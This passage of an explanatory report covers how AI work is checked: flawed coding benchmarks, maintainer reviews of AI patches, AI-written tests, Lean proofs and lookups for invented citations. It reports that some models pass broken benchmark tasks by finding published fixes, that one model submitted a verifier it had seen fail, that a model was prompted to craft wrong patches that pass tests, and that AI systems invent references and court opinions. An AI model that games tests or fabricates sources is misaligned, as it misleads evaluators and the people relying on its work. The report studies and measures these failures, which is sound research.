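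In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the instructions, tests and developers' solution before seeing the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

Both reviews found the same four kinds of fault. Some tests required details of the solution that the instructions didn't specify. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults cause false rejects, while the fourth, low coverage, causes false accepts. The engineers named low coverage as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Agents that start from failed attempts may be less likely to notice a missing test, because a missing test can't cause an attempt to fail.

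OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks overall are broken, but this doesn't mean that 30% of verdicts are wrong. If 30% of tasks rejected every correct solution, no model could honestly score above 70%, but the best had reached 80.3%. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks by guessing the missing details, benefiting from weak tests or finding the published fix. The true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30%, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

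Dan and colleagues later went through all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and retired 89.

| Main fault | Repaired | Retired | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand something unstated | 119 | 22 | False rejects |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False rejects |
| Grading software or container is faulty | 228 | 19 | False rejects |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | False accepts |
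| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

Different counting may explain part of the gap between this total of 480 tasks, or 66%, and OpenAI's 30%. Nearly half of the 480 involved repairs to grading files and similar details, and OpenAI might not have counted many of these tasks as broken.

The team tested each repaired instruction by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' solution, write a solution from the new text. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to find unstated requirements, because someone who doesn't know about a requirement is unlikely to meet it.

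The procedure does less about low coverage. The engineers mostly retired tasks with weak tests instead of writing better ones, and they can't have found every weak test. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. But when Rajan had a model try to write wrong patches that would pass, it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Those patches were wrong on purpose, and ordinary patches are wrong much less often, so the result shows how often a wrong patch can be made to pass but not how many of Opus 5's passes are mistaken.

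### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers of software used in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

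The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on merge decisions still averaged about 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

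The adjustment depends on the maintainers treating the human patches as new. METR says they may have recognised some of them. If so, they may have accepted more than they otherwise would, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written (for example, too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions). Only the first two kinds of failure count as false accepts here, because the tests weren't designed to measure style. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this area than Anthropic's models.

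Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. It concludes that a test score by itself can overstate how useful a model is in practice, but not that benchmarks are useless.

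The study has other limits. It covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one way of running the models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR found that the maintainers' approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the gap shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only the best model at each date.

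The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one issue. By Rajan's account, OpenAI's earlier audit of the same benchmark found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Both results can be right, because a task whose tests reject correct solutions will look hard, so a sample of hard tasks will contain many of them.

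There is some evidence that newer models still have difficulty meeting maintainers' standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches against criteria written by open-source maintainers and gives no credit to a patch that fails an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. But Cognition sells a coding agent and designed the tasks to be difficult. The score is also a weighted total, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

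### When AI writes the tests

A model can write the tests as well as the code, but it may choose poor inputs or expect the wrong results. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), Shi, Luo and colleagues had four models write test files for 895 complicated Java functions, using four prompting methods. Assuming the functions were correct, they found that 623 of the 14,320 files failed because they expected a different value from the one the function returned. Coverage figures don't reveal these errors, because a test runs the code before comparing the result with the wrong expected value.

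The tests also focused on ordinary inputs. Where a function could receive a negative number, the tests that ran included one only 23.8% of the time. The figures were 34.8% for missing values and 38.8% for empty ones. Tests for the transport office's script might well leave out a year with no data.

A wrong expected value does more harm when the code contains the same mistake, because the test then passes. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five fairly small models had written for short Python tasks, then asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model either way.

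Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by about 13 points on average, even in a new conversation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a second look at the tests didn't remove the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its tests after seeing the code, it produced nearly twice as many tests as it wrote from the description alone, but they found fewer faults. The transport office should ask for tests before it has the script, or keep the script out of the prompt.

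Rajan's audit, first released in June 2026, shows how unreliable tests can be when the model has a narrower job. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to catch particular wrong patches, and Rajan ran each test on the developers' correct solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on that solution. Rajan traced failures to mistakes such as importing code from the wrong place and expecting the opposite of the documented behavior. The sample covers only 11 repair tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 was far from the best model available by then.

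A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In 61 cases that could be checked by running the test, the judge predicted that the test would catch a wrong patch, and it was wrong in 30 of them. In the run without a filter, it rated seven of eight weak suites as fixed by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's later work kept a test only if the correct solution passed it and the wrong patch failed it. With newer models, this produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. However, the method needs a known correct solution, which an office asking for a new script doesn't have.

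Yin and colleagues studied a more general version of the problem by asking 19 models to write verifiers, programs that accept or reject any proposed solution to a task. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and 4% to 21% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was valid by about 12. This is much better than the earlier figures for experts and model judges, but the tasks were different and the researchers had constructed the invalid solutions.

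In the records the researchers examined, 88% to 96% of the false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, a serious weakness that the averages don't show. Retrying can't help there because no answer will pass. In one case, a bank customer wanted to cancel a credit card, and the rules allowed the agent to look up the customer's past disputes. The verifier left that lookup off its list of permitted actions, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own trial solution didn't use the lookup and also failed, but the model submitted the verifier anyway. Running a verifier on one correct solution would expose most failures of this kind. Catching the rest requires several correct solutions that work in different ways.

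### How to make tests stronger

The simplest improvement is to test more inputs, especially unusual ones and combinations. One program in Egashira and colleagues' benchmark was supposed to search several files at once. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one file, so it missed a faulty version that ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two.

Programmers can also look for gaps in the tests by planting bugs in the code, a method called mutation testing. If the tests still pass, they have missed the planted bug. In the median function, a programmer could change `len(counts) // 2` to `(len(counts) - 1) // 2`, so that it returns the lower of the two middle values instead of the higher. The first three tests in the table still pass because none of them checks a list whose two middle values differ, which is the case the original code gets wrong.

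Egashira and colleagues used planted bugs to grade AI-written test suites for 165 applications. The agents writing the tests saw a detailed description of each application but not its code. The table shows four of the six models and how well each model's own version of the application did on the benchmark's tests.

| Model | Average cost per suite | Tests that were valid | Planted bugs caught | Benchmark tests passed by the model's own code |
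|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $10.56 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.18 | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.89 | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.03 | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Most of the tests were valid, meaning that the original application passed them, but even the best suites missed more than two fifths of the bugs. Combining the suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the share of bugs caught from 54% to only 59%, so the models tended to miss the same bugs. Real mistakes may be easier to find, because these bugs were deliberately narrow. Each broke a single requirement, and for 73% of them, only one of the benchmark's own tests detected the bug.

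*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) reports more positive results for AI-written tests. Leith compared tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote while building a real tool with tests from Django and Pandas, two established projects whose tests are mostly human-written. When Leith undid the code change that came with each test, 96.6% of Claude's tests detected the reversal, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas. Claude's full suite caught 58.8% of planted bugs, and the suite for a similar-sized part of Django caught 58.3%.

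Catching only a little over half of planted bugs may therefore be normal for good human-written tests. The figures aren't directly comparable with those of Egashira and colleagues, whose benchmark includes only bugs that its own tests catch. Leith's method measures whether tests fail when working code is changed, so if Claude had misunderstood what the tool should do and written matching tests, those tests could still score well. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest this is a real danger.

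Leith also warns against treating the share of planted bugs a test suite catches as a measure of safety. Earlier research found that, among suites of the same size, this share only weakly predicts how well they detect real faults. It is more useful for comparing suites and for showing a programmer where the tests have gaps.

A third approach checks a property that should hold for every input, so nobody has to work out each expected value. For example, if the official subtracts every yearly count from 1,000, the median of the results should be 1,000 minus the original median. For the counts 150, 180, 220 and 250, the faulty function returns 220. It should then return 780 for the subtracted counts, but it returns 820. Software can run this check on thousands of random lists and would find the mistake almost immediately.

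The test can catch the fault only if the faulty function violates the chosen property on some list. For example, one property of the median is that at least half the counts are no higher than it and at least half are no lower, but the faulty function passes that check on every list. Even a test of a good property leaves most possible lists untried, and only a proof can cover them all.

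## Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, but people and language models both make mistakes in proofs. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step. Much of the AI mathematics of 2026 used a checker called Lean. The author writes the statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the definitions, theorems it has already accepted, and a few basic assumptions called axioms. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

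Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem twice (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that *n* + *n* equals 2 × *n* for every natural number *n* (0, 1, 2 and so on). The rest is the proof. `omega` is a program that searches for proofs in simple arithmetic and passes what it finds to the kernel. The kernel checks the result, so a bug in `omega` can't make a false statement pass, and neither can a mistake in a proof written by a language model.

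If somebody changed the statement to *n* + *n* = *n* × *n*, tests with 0 and 2 would pass, but no valid proof would exist, because 1 + 1 is 2 and 1 × 1 is 1. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* shows Lean accepting a proof that 2 + 2 ≠ 5 and rejecting one that 1 ≠ 1. A rejection doesn't always mean that the statement is false, because `omega` fails on many true statements and Lean also rejects a sound argument that skips a step.

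A short proof can cover infinitely many numbers without checking each one. For example, it can show that a statement holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

Lean's false accept rate is close to zero when the only question is whether a proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel can still have bugs, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fix for one that could have made Lean accept a false theorem.

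A near-zero rate of accepting wrong proofs matters most when a model attempts thousands of hard problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model. Suppose the model had also produced a wrong proof for each of the other 3,628, and reviewers had accepted 5% of those. They would have accepted about 181 wrong proofs along with the 372 right ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Lean would have rejected nearly all of the wrong proofs.

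Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the Lean proofs are safer, since a single sign error caused all three withdrawals.

### What people still have to check

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A hasty translation might read:

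```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This means "for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ is not *z*ⁿ". But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A model asked to prove or disprove it could disprove it in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof, but this would not disprove Fermat's theorem. Adding the condition that *x*, *y* and *z* are greater than 0 fixes the statement.

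Something similar seems to have happened with the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. In January 2026, Lean users were discussing a man who said he had used a formal statement of the problem from a public collection of prize problems stated in Lean. In the thread on Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's chat forum, Tomas Skrivan recalled that the collection was mostly AI-generated and had many issues, and he thought the statement was wrong. He objected, among other things, that a quantity *T* in the definition of a solution was a real number. If *T* is the time at which the solution ends, this is presumably wrong because a real number is finite, while the prize problem asks about solutions that last forever.

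The risk of mistranslation depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a Gemini-based agent translated into Lean. The paper considers the risk fairly low because these conjectures mostly need only whole numbers and elementary operations. At the other extreme, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, proposed for *Formal Conjectures* (2026) relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, according to Xena. *Formal Conjectures* is a collection that puts an ordinary-language version beside each Lean statement so that readers can compare the two.

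Sometimes the proof itself is evidence that the definitions are right. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the lines that define the exceptional groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. A proof doesn't rule out every error, though, because a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove.

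Extra assumptions can enter a Lean proof in two ways. First, an author can declare a new axiom or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and an ordinary proof should use at most Lean's three standard ones. Second, an author can put the assumption in the theorem's statement, as in "if *A* holds, then *B*". The list of axioms won't include it, so somebody has to compare the statement with the original.

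*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes both a strength and a weakness of checking proofs in Lean. Its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise almost the whole paper, which took eight days of continuous work. On the second day, the attempt exposed gaps in the argument that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. Afterwards, the author compared the Lean version with the manuscript and found that its proofs of two parts of the main theorem relied on assumptions the paper didn't make.

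A tool called Comparator automates part of this comparison. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again and checks that it proves the statement in the file, though the person can still write the wrong statement. The Lean manual recommends this for code that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

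Readers may also think Lean code covers more than it does. Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more.

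### The Fourier transform and the exotic sphere

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard fast method takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the minimum is about *N* times the square root of log *N*. This minimum is the number of gates needed in a circuit where each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values.

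Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes which parts of the 41-page paper OpenAI formalised. The Lean proof covers both halves of the result, that a certain number of gates is necessary and that only slightly more are enough, but leaves out a corollary about multiplying polynomials. The file of formal statements is short and readable, and Maier found that the statements match the paper.

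Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on one Apple computer in about four hours, and found no unfinished proofs and no axioms beyond the standard three. To see whether the check would catch an error, Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the altered version failed. Ikesan didn't use Comparator's official isolated set-up or a second, independently written kernel, and had to apply four small patches by hand. By 1 December, no specialist had published a review of the mathematics.

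The theorem can't be used to predict the speed of real programs, because counting gates ignores the time a computer spends moving data. Even an ideal program would cut the work by a factor of at most four or five when *N* is a million, since the square root of log *N* is then about 4.5.

In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that every smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. A single counterexample, called an exotic sphere, is enough to refute the conjecture.

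The Lean proof establishes that a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture exists. OpenAI's six papers show more, for example that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof doesn't cover this. The papers also reach the main result by two routes, only one of which is in Lean. Morrison (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026) helped develop the mathematics behind the other route and has started a public project to formalise it.

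*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) scanned 1,931 of OpenAI's Lean files, totaling 327,902 lines, and found that the theorem depends on 1,075 modules. It found no `sorry` placeholders and no added axioms. The proof had already passed a separate public build. The auditors read the main statement, which OpenAI adapted from a version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but they hadn't yet examined every definition used in the proof. Specialists were only starting to read the papers.

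Those inner definitions matter less than the final statement, which uses general notions such as "smooth" and "sphere" that Mathlib already defines. If OpenAI had given some intermediate object a misleading name, the theorem would still be true, provided the kernel accepted the whole proof. Despite the 327,902 lines, a reader can therefore concentrate on the final statement and look for loopholes like the zeros in the Fermat example. The statement doesn't explicitly require the space to be compact (roughly, finite in extent), for example, but this isn't a loophole. The statement requires the space to have the same basic shape as the sphere, in a sense that rules out every non-compact four-dimensional space.

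### The cost of a formal proof

Formalising a proof by hand is slow because Lean needs every step that a human reader would fill in. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) gives a historical estimate of 40 hours per textbook page, credited to Barendregt and Wiedijk. At that rate, the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 5,160 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The true figure would be much higher, since Wiles relied on much research that nobody had formalised. A group led by Buzzard began the job in 2024 and expected it to take years.

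In August 2026, Claude finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, and used about six billion output tokens (fragments of text). People gave only occasional high-level instructions. A tool called Comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched Mathlib's. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory during the check, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

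Smaller proofs take far fewer resources. Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, lists AI proofs for the 2025 Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. Five of these proofs took between 43 minutes and just over eight hours each, and ranged from 340 to 1,495 lines. Anthropic's researchers also took three days to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes, using three personal subscriptions.

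AI has clearly made formal proof faster, but the amount of money it saves is harder to estimate. Thakker estimates that the cost has fallen roughly ten-thousandfold, comparing the 17 hours that OpenAI's Lean verification of its Navier–Stokes proof took with the old figure of 40 hours per page. But many machines can run during those 17 hours. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million. If that is right, and a human expert costs $60 an hour, the same money would pay for experts to formalize about 400 to 800 textbook pages by hand.

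A formal proof can also save reviewers a lot of reading. For an earlier set of ten OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages of papers.

### What can be proved

Proof checkers also work on software, because a program's behaviour follows from its code. Programmers have used them to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input.

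"Correct" again means only that the program satisfies the formal statement, which may require too little. Compression software should obviously give back the original file after decompression, but a program that left every file unchanged would meet this requirement. The transport office could make the same mistake with its median function. If the official specified only how many counts must lie on either side of the median, a property the faulty version always satisfies, Lean would accept a proof that the faulty version was correct.

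Machine-checked proofs can't verify most of the briefing, because axioms can't establish whether a lower speed limit prevents injuries or whether the neighbouring city's police changed their records. Lean could confirm that a fall from 200 injuries to 154 is 23%, but somebody would still have to find out whether those counts were right.

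## Looking up whether a cited source exists

The journal article cited in the speed-limit briefing may not exist, because language models sometimes combine a made-up paper title with real authors and a real journal.

### The steps of a lookup

Software first extracts the citation and splits it into parts such as title, authors and year. It normalises these parts, for example by ignoring capitals and punctuation, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. Then it searches an index, compares the citation with the records it finds, and classifies the result.

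Suppose the briefing cites "Speed limits and injuries in a mid-sized city" by J. Patel, 2021 (a made-up example), and the index has a 2022 paper by J. A. Patel with the same title plus a subtitle. The briefing probably cites a preprint, a version that authors post before peer review, while the index has the journal version. A strict comparison would reject this real reference, but a loose one might accept an invented paper whose title resembles a real paper's.

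To check a web address, the software requests the page and reads the status code the site returns. A code of 200 means the page loaded, and 404 means the site has no such page. If the page doesn't load, the software can check whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, ever saved a copy.

A US court citation gives a case's place in a series of volumes. For example, "171 F.4th 920" means page 920 of volume 171 in the fourth series of the Federal Reporter. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup on CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The lookup can compare every citation in a legal brief with more than 18 million in the database and flag those it can't find. Someone should also compare the case names, because an invented case could be cited with the volume and page of a real one.

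| Result | Web address | Journal article | Court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | The page loads | Title, authors and year match a record | The citation leads to a case with the right name |
| Changed | The page loads with different content | The journal has corrected or retracted the article | A later court has overturned the ruling |
| Dead | The page fails, but an archive has a copy | The link fails, but an index has a record | The link fails, but an index has the case |
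| Probably invented | The page fails and no archive has a copy | No index has a matching record | No index has a matching case |
| Unknown | The site blocks the software | The index doesn't cover the field | The index doesn't cover the court |

Basic lookups tend to miss changes to a source. A status code of 200 doesn't show whether the page still has the same text. Checking whether a ruling has been overturned requires a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with each case. Commercial citators require a subscription, though Free Law Project is building a free one.

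Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, used an automatic checker on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools for searching academic papers. The checker matched 93, including 14 with small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious, though all seven were real. Some had no DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article, so the checker had to rely on the title. Others had a different title in an earlier version, a badly formatted author name or a missing word, as when "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen". The false reject rate was 7% on this small sample. The sample contained no invented references, so the test couldn't measure how many the checker would miss.

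### Invented and dead web addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten AI systems with web search cited in answers to research questions. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the addresses failed to load, depending on the system. They counted a failed address as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page, and by this measure the systems invented 3.0% to 13.3% of their addresses.

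The worst result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches, writes a long report and cited 113 web addresses per question. OpenAI's deep research system invented only 3.5% of the addresses it cited, and about two thirds of its failed addresses had once been real pages. None of the failed addresses from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had been real pages, which suggests that these models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results. A fresher search index would help with dead pages but wouldn't stop models from inventing addresses.

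The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and the rule counts any of these that have since gone offline as invented. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out addresses where the site refused access with a 403 code, which often means that it blocks robots. But when they used an ordinary browser to open a sample of such addresses from a second test, 99.7% led to working sites, so leaving them out probably hid very few invented addresses. The rule can also miss invented addresses, because some sites show a generic page for any address. The 3% to 13% range is a reasonable estimate, but there is little reason to treat it as a minimum.

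The ten systems date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. The second test used somewhat newer models and didn't show a clear improvement. In that test, 9.4% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave failed to load, as did 8.5% of those from GPT-5.1.

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a free tool that labels a web address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad addresses before finishing their answers.

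| Model | Failed addresses without the tool | Failed addresses with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These figures leave out addresses that the tool labelled "unknown", about 20% of those that GPT-5.1 and Claude proposed. In a browser check of 600 unknown addresses from the earlier test, 11% were dead. If the same rate holds here, about 2% of the two models' addresses were dead but undetected, which is more than the tool reported as failures.

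The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, spent up to 14 rounds proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad.

A stricter design checks citations with ordinary code instead of relying on the model. Tay explains that some academic search tools can give each paper they retrieve a label, such as R1, and have the model cite only labels. Code then checks that every label in the answer belongs to a retrieved paper and fills in the reference from the index. If a label fails, the model has to rewrite the answer. This prevents the model from citing papers that weren't retrieved, but it can still cite a retrieved paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support.

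### Invented references in scientific papers

In the largest audit of references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers.

They first searched for each title in an index combining two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a close enough match for 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were web pages and other non-academic sources, or titles that the software had extracted badly. GPT-4o-mini removed the non-academic sources, leaving 2.33% unmatched, and a second search with cleaned-up titles cut this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear record there or if several other papers cited the same title.

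Some real references still had no match, because no index covers everything. Zhao and colleagues compared the share of unmatched references with its level before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The share had been fairly stable until then, so they attributed the later rise to invented references. By August 2025, the excess over the earlier level had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

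This method can't show that any particular reference is invented. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before language models, and 1.4% have none now. Among a million new references, 14,000 would have no match, and about 4,000 of those would probably be invented, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. An editor who accused a writer of inventing an unmatched reference, with no other evidence, would be wrong about 71% of the time.

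The estimate also assumes that the rate of ordinary lookup failures stayed the same. If researchers began citing more new or obscure works that the indexes lacked, the method would count the increase as invented references. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the excess was larger in papers whose wording looked more AI-written. The method also misses some invented references, because a fake title passes once enough other papers have repeated it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles on Google Scholar that appeared in reference lists but matched no real publication.

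The invented references were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to catch them. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, an editor who checks five at random will miss it seven times out of eight.

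Human screening removed few invented references. ArXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and these had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past moderation. Moderators don't routinely check reference lists, so this mostly shows what happens when nobody looks the references up. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. If that figure includes some real but unindexed works, which authors had no reason to remove, the rate for invented references is lower.

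An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, published as a letter in *The Lancet*, checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers and identified individual fake references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz's team used AI to separate fakes from formatting errors and tested this method on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, said that the letter gave too little detail about the method.

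The two audits' rates differ by a factor of about 27. According to Tay, the Lancet team found 51.3 fake references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% works out to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since their PubMed Central papers had about 51 references each.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. The Lancet team checked only references with PubMed identifiers, which an invented paper should not have. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article argues that the most blatant fakes are among the roughly 25 million references the team excluded for lack of a usable identifier. The Lancet figure is therefore probably much too low. Zhao and colleagues' figure depends on their assumption about ordinary failures.

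### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking a model for the full text of a source it has cited is not an outside check, because the model can invent the text too.

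Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of such cases in 2025. It had 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out most cases where one side only alleged this. The material is typically a fake citation but can also be a false quotation or an AI-written argument. Invented citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge ignored, aren't included. Coverage is better for the United States than for most countries because US court records are easier to get. Lee (2026) keeps a separate UK list, *100 UK AI Hallucination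 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

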